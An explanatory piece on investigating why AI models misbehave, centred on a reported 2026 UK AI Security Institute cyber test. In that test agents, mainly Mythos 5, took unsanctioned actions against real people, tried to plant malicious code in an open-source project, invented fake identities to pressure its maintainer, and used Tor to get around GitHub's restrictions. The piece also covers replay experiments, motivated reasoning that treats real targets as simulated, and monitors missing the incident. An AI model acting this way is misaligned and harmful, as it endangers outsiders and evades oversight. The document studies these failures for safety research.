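Suppose two training examples have the same effect on a model, and either is enough to produce the unwanted behaviour. Removing one changes nothing, so a method that considers each example separately would give both a score of zero, even though removing both eliminates the behaviour. With thousands of similar examples, the only meaningful cause may be the group. Goodfire's experiment fits this description, since it shows the combined effect of 30,000 pairs but not which of them mattered.

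Retraining also gives different results from run to run, because details such as the order of the examples are random. The effect of one example can easily be smaller than this variation. A reliable test therefore compares the effect of a large group of examples with the effects of random groups of the same size, ideally over several runs.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) discuss a more basic limit in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. An effect is identifiable if the available data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one answer. If it isn't identifiable, collecting more of the same data won't help. For example, if the only measure of quality is a language model that favours long answers, a million more of its ratings won't show what users want.

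The same problem arises when investigators try to infer from a model's answers what its training rewarded. One model might have learned to refuse all harmful requests, and another to refuse them only when they contain no formatting instruction. Both would refuse every harmful request that lacks such an instruction, so no number of these requests would tell them apart. A tester who happened to add a word limit could distinguish them, but would still not know which training data had caused the difference.

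Different training can also lead to similar behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* describes 54 small test models that researchers trained to show unwanted behaviours, using seven techniques. Someone who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell which technique produced them. In such cases, Frauen and colleagues suggest that investigators report the whole range of explanations that fit the evidence instead of choosing one.

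Retraining a model on changed data can settle questions that observation can't, but it shows only the effect of removing certain examples from a certain dataset at a certain stage of training. It doesn't show how the behaviour works inside the network, which the study of sink neurons did show for repeated words. The same examples might also have a different effect on another model.

### Who can run these tests

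Few researchers outside the company that developed a model can trace its behaviour this way, because they would need the training data, earlier versions of the model and the means to retrain it. Independent researchers could not have used Goodfire's method to investigate GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, though OpenAI could have. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes Olmo 3 as one of the few language models released in full, and notes that research of this kind has mostly happened inside large companies.

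Even with full access, a complete search is impractical. The team in that account used influence functions to trace the sources of Olmo 3's social reasoning, but examined only 5.68 million of its roughly 1.26 billion pretraining documents, or less than 0.5%. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents from the literature category, rather than retraining it without them. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This causal test takes less compute than retraining, but it measures the effect of removing information from a finished model, which may differ from how the model would have developed without those documents.

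## Investigating why test agents acted against real targets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, doesn't have the training data of the commercial models it examines. So when some of these models acted against real people during a test in July 2026, it couldn't retrain them to look for the cause. But it had records of the runs and could restart a model partway through one.

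The test described in UK AISI's *Incident Report* compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An AI agent (a model that runs commands and works towards a goal over many steps) has to find a protected piece of data on the network. The institute did 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

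In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### An alert about network traffic

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the source of internet traffic. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

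The alert came from general security monitoring. Nobody had built a monitor to watch what the agents did, or a test for whether they would target outsiders. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions on it; GitHub is the site that hosts the project. Without those restrictions, the agent could have done the same things over the ordinary internet connection, which the institute had opened on purpose, and that traffic might not have stood out.

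The institute writes that it did not anticipate such extensive and severe behaviour. Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no safety filters attacked real targets. OpenAI had also disclosed a comparable incident on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Willison is probably right that an attack on the wrong computer was predictable, but it would have been harder to predict that an agent would invent people to vouch for its code.

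Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). This isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this by itself, because the runs influenced each other. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left.

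### The first explanations

In August, the institute suggested several causes. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

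The agents needed internet access to reach GitHub, but all 122 runs had internet access and no filters, and in 112 of them the agents stayed within the test. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

It was also unclear whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before acting, it called them "personas". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against inferring a motive from a bad action alone. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results instead of reporting defamatory claims about Anthropic. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had treated the claims as an attempt to manipulate it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

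### Replaying a saved run

Investigators can test an explanation of this kind by replaying the run with a changed record:

1. Cut the record off just before the action in question.
2. Change one fact and leave everything else as it was.
3. Have the model continue from that point many times.
4. Compare how often it takes the action with and without the change.

effect = share of replays with the action after the change − share without the change

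Many replays are needed because two sets of 25 can easily differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance if the true rate is about one half. Another language model makes up the results of the agent's commands to keep the replays away from real targets.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues used a version of this method at the institute. An agent that works for many hours produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically has it write a summary and continue from the summary. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code.

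The researchers wrote 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Examples were that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers added the clarifications in random combinations of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to all 16, rather than testing them one at a time. For each model, they ran 25 replays with no clarifications and 25 at each of the eight combination sizes, for a total of 225.

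### Knowing that the target is real

The clarifications did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. Even with all 16, it continued in all 25 replays, where continuing includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. By the same calculation as for clean tests, the true rate is probably at least 88%.

The clarifications did change what the model said. When the researchers stopped the run and asked about the maintainer, about four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With the same clarifications, it still attacked if the researchers let the run continue instead of asking.

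Correcting the model's mistake about who was real didn't reduce the attacks, so the mistake doesn't explain why the model kept going.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they repeated that the maintainer was real and told the model to undo its earlier actions. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, but this was a large reduction, which gives some support to the institute's suggestion that the lack of an explicit prohibition mattered. One of the 16 clarifications was already that the maintainer was out of scope, so describing the limits was much less effective than giving an order. The researchers tested the order only together with all 16 clarifications, so it might work less well alone.

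Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion it needs for its task influences how it reads the evidence. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers have such files.

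Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. A language model graded the new evidence in 25 of these runs, rating it as pointing to a real maintainer in 18, neutral in 6 and pointing to a simulated one in only 1.

Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, but its size depends on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

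### Changing one condition at a time

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains replays that follow the one-change rule more closely. The replays are of other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside company. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with it.

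In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. In another, an unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, attacked unrelated systems and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

| Model and moment | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the software | Signs that the network was real | It still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, as it did without the change |
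| Mythos 5, same moment | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | It never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Research model, on recognising the company | None | It backed off in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model, same moment | An invented company in place of the real one | It never backed off |
| Research model, same moment | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the situation was real | It always backed off |
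| Research model, after losing its target | Permission to end the task without penalty if the test was broken | It always gave up within four turns |

The last result is the closest available test of the idea that impossible tasks push agents into breaking the rules. Permission to stop was enough to keep this model from looking for other targets. But when it got the same permission later in the run, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The model and the test were also different from those in July, so the result makes the institute's explanation of what happened then more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

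In Anthropic's clearest experiment, the researchers varied only the position of a sentence reminding Mythos 5 that it could interact only with systems named in its task. They then replayed the run from points near its harmful actions.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
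| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" because a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the instruction. This may help explain why the clarifications in the institute's replays had so little effect. They were scattered through a long summary of an attack already in progress, whereas the "DO NOT ATTACK" section came at the end.

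### What replays can miss

Replays that begin in the middle of an attack show why a model continues the attack but not why it started. The institute's replays began after Mythos 5 had created an account and contacted the maintainer. To explain the first step, researchers would have to replay the run from before the model chose this target.

Editing a record can also make it unnatural. A summary contradicts itself if it contains both a plan for an attack and a statement that the target is a real outsider, and Mythos 5 sometimes commented on such contradictions. Järviniemi and colleagues also replaced misleading terms such as "personas" with neutral ones in the unclarified version, so their comparison can't show whether the original wording encouraged the attack.

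Even a neutral edit may change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a neutral sentence into the research model's reasoning, the model backed off in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% without the edit. Researchers should compare a meaningful edit with a neutral one of the same kind, as well as with the unedited record.

Changing one condition at a time gives misleading results when an attack has more than one cause. If an impossible task and the lack of a prohibition are each enough to make an agent attack outsiders, changing only one won't stop the attack, so neither looks like a cause. If the agent attacks only when both are present, changing either one stops the attack, so each looks like the whole cause.

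Testing every combination avoids this problem, but the number of replays grows quickly. Four conditions have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which require 400 replays at 25 each, and ten conditions require 25,600. Testing random combinations, as in the institute's experiment, requires fewer replays. It can show whether more clarifications help, but 25 replays at each level are too few to show much about any particular pair.

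In its October replays, the institute varied what the model knew about its target. It also varied the explicit prohibition, but none of the other possible causes it had suggested in August. It didn't compare a solvable task with an impossible one, for example, so the importance of the faulty instructions remains unknown.

### Models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. In each, the agent has already failed at a cybersecurity task and can attack an unrelated target. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to that target.

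| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The July behaviour was therefore a tendency of Mythos 5 that also exists in other models. A low attack rate is harder to interpret. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, they mostly mentioned practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often if it were easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, which probably lowered its rate.

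Suspicion can distort these results in either direction. A model may hold back because it suspects its behaviour is being tested, which would make its rate too low, or attack because it believes everything around it is simulated and expects no harm, which would make its rate too high. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its command results were fabricated. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident because it showed similar suspicion there.

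Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The institute's data can't separate these explanations, because the models that attacked less were also more likely to suspect a test.

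Anthropic has some evidence from its work on the other incidents that training contributed. Adding more alignment exercises during reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of this reasoning and found no definitive cause. Examples of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the training rewarded it.

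According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic's October assessment called the use of fake identities in July "a severe form of dishonesty". This was stricter than its first account of the other incidents, in July, which treated them as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly described their targets as simulated. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

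Biased reasoning can mislead automated monitors in the same way. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour.

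### Searching millions of past transcripts

After finding one failure, a developer can search old records for others. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked transcripts of other tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident in them while collecting material for outside investigators.

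Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These were far too many for a language model to read closely, so Anthropic first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring only if the search rarely misses an incident. A search that finds each incident with probability 0.47 would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so finding all four is compatible with missing about half of all incidents. The true miss rate could be even higher, because Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search, and new incidents might look different.

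The first stage also limits the search to transcripts with signs of internet access, so it would miss an agent that deleted its own user's files without going online. iTnews reports that the UK institute has searched its own archive too, covering around 40,000 past transcripts with nearly four million messages. In both cases, the searchers knew what to look for because of a recent incident.

### Harm from harmless instructions

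The July agents had been instructed to attack something, but Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous actions by agents with harmless instructions in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer's programs and files on a user's behalf.

In one example, the user asks for a new account with limited access. The agent changes a login setting for the whole computer instead of just that account, which makes every account easier to attack. The researchers count a case only if the action is unsafe, departs from what the user wanted, and follows from a deliberate plan in the agent's reasoning, which excludes mistakes such as clicking the wrong button.

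The AutoElicit tool starts with ordinary tasks from a public benchmark. A language model takes a task and the state of the computer as input, proposes a harm that could plausibly occur, and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. The tool then runs the agent, checks what it did, and uses the result to improve the wording. It rejects wordings that are unrealistic or no longer harmless.

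The researchers collected 361 of these starting points. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search led to harm from up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. As with the search tool SURF, these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Many of the 117 successful instructions that people checked also caused harm with other companies' agents, which suggests that different models share a weakness.

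Developers can use this method without knowing in advance which wording is dangerous, so it is well suited to implicit triggers. But each search begins with a particular harm that a language model has proposed, guided by templates of common failures. It would find an agent that invents people to vouch for its code only if the language model had first proposed that behaviour. A search that rewords single instructions might also miss failures that develop over many hours of unsuccessful work, as the one in July did.
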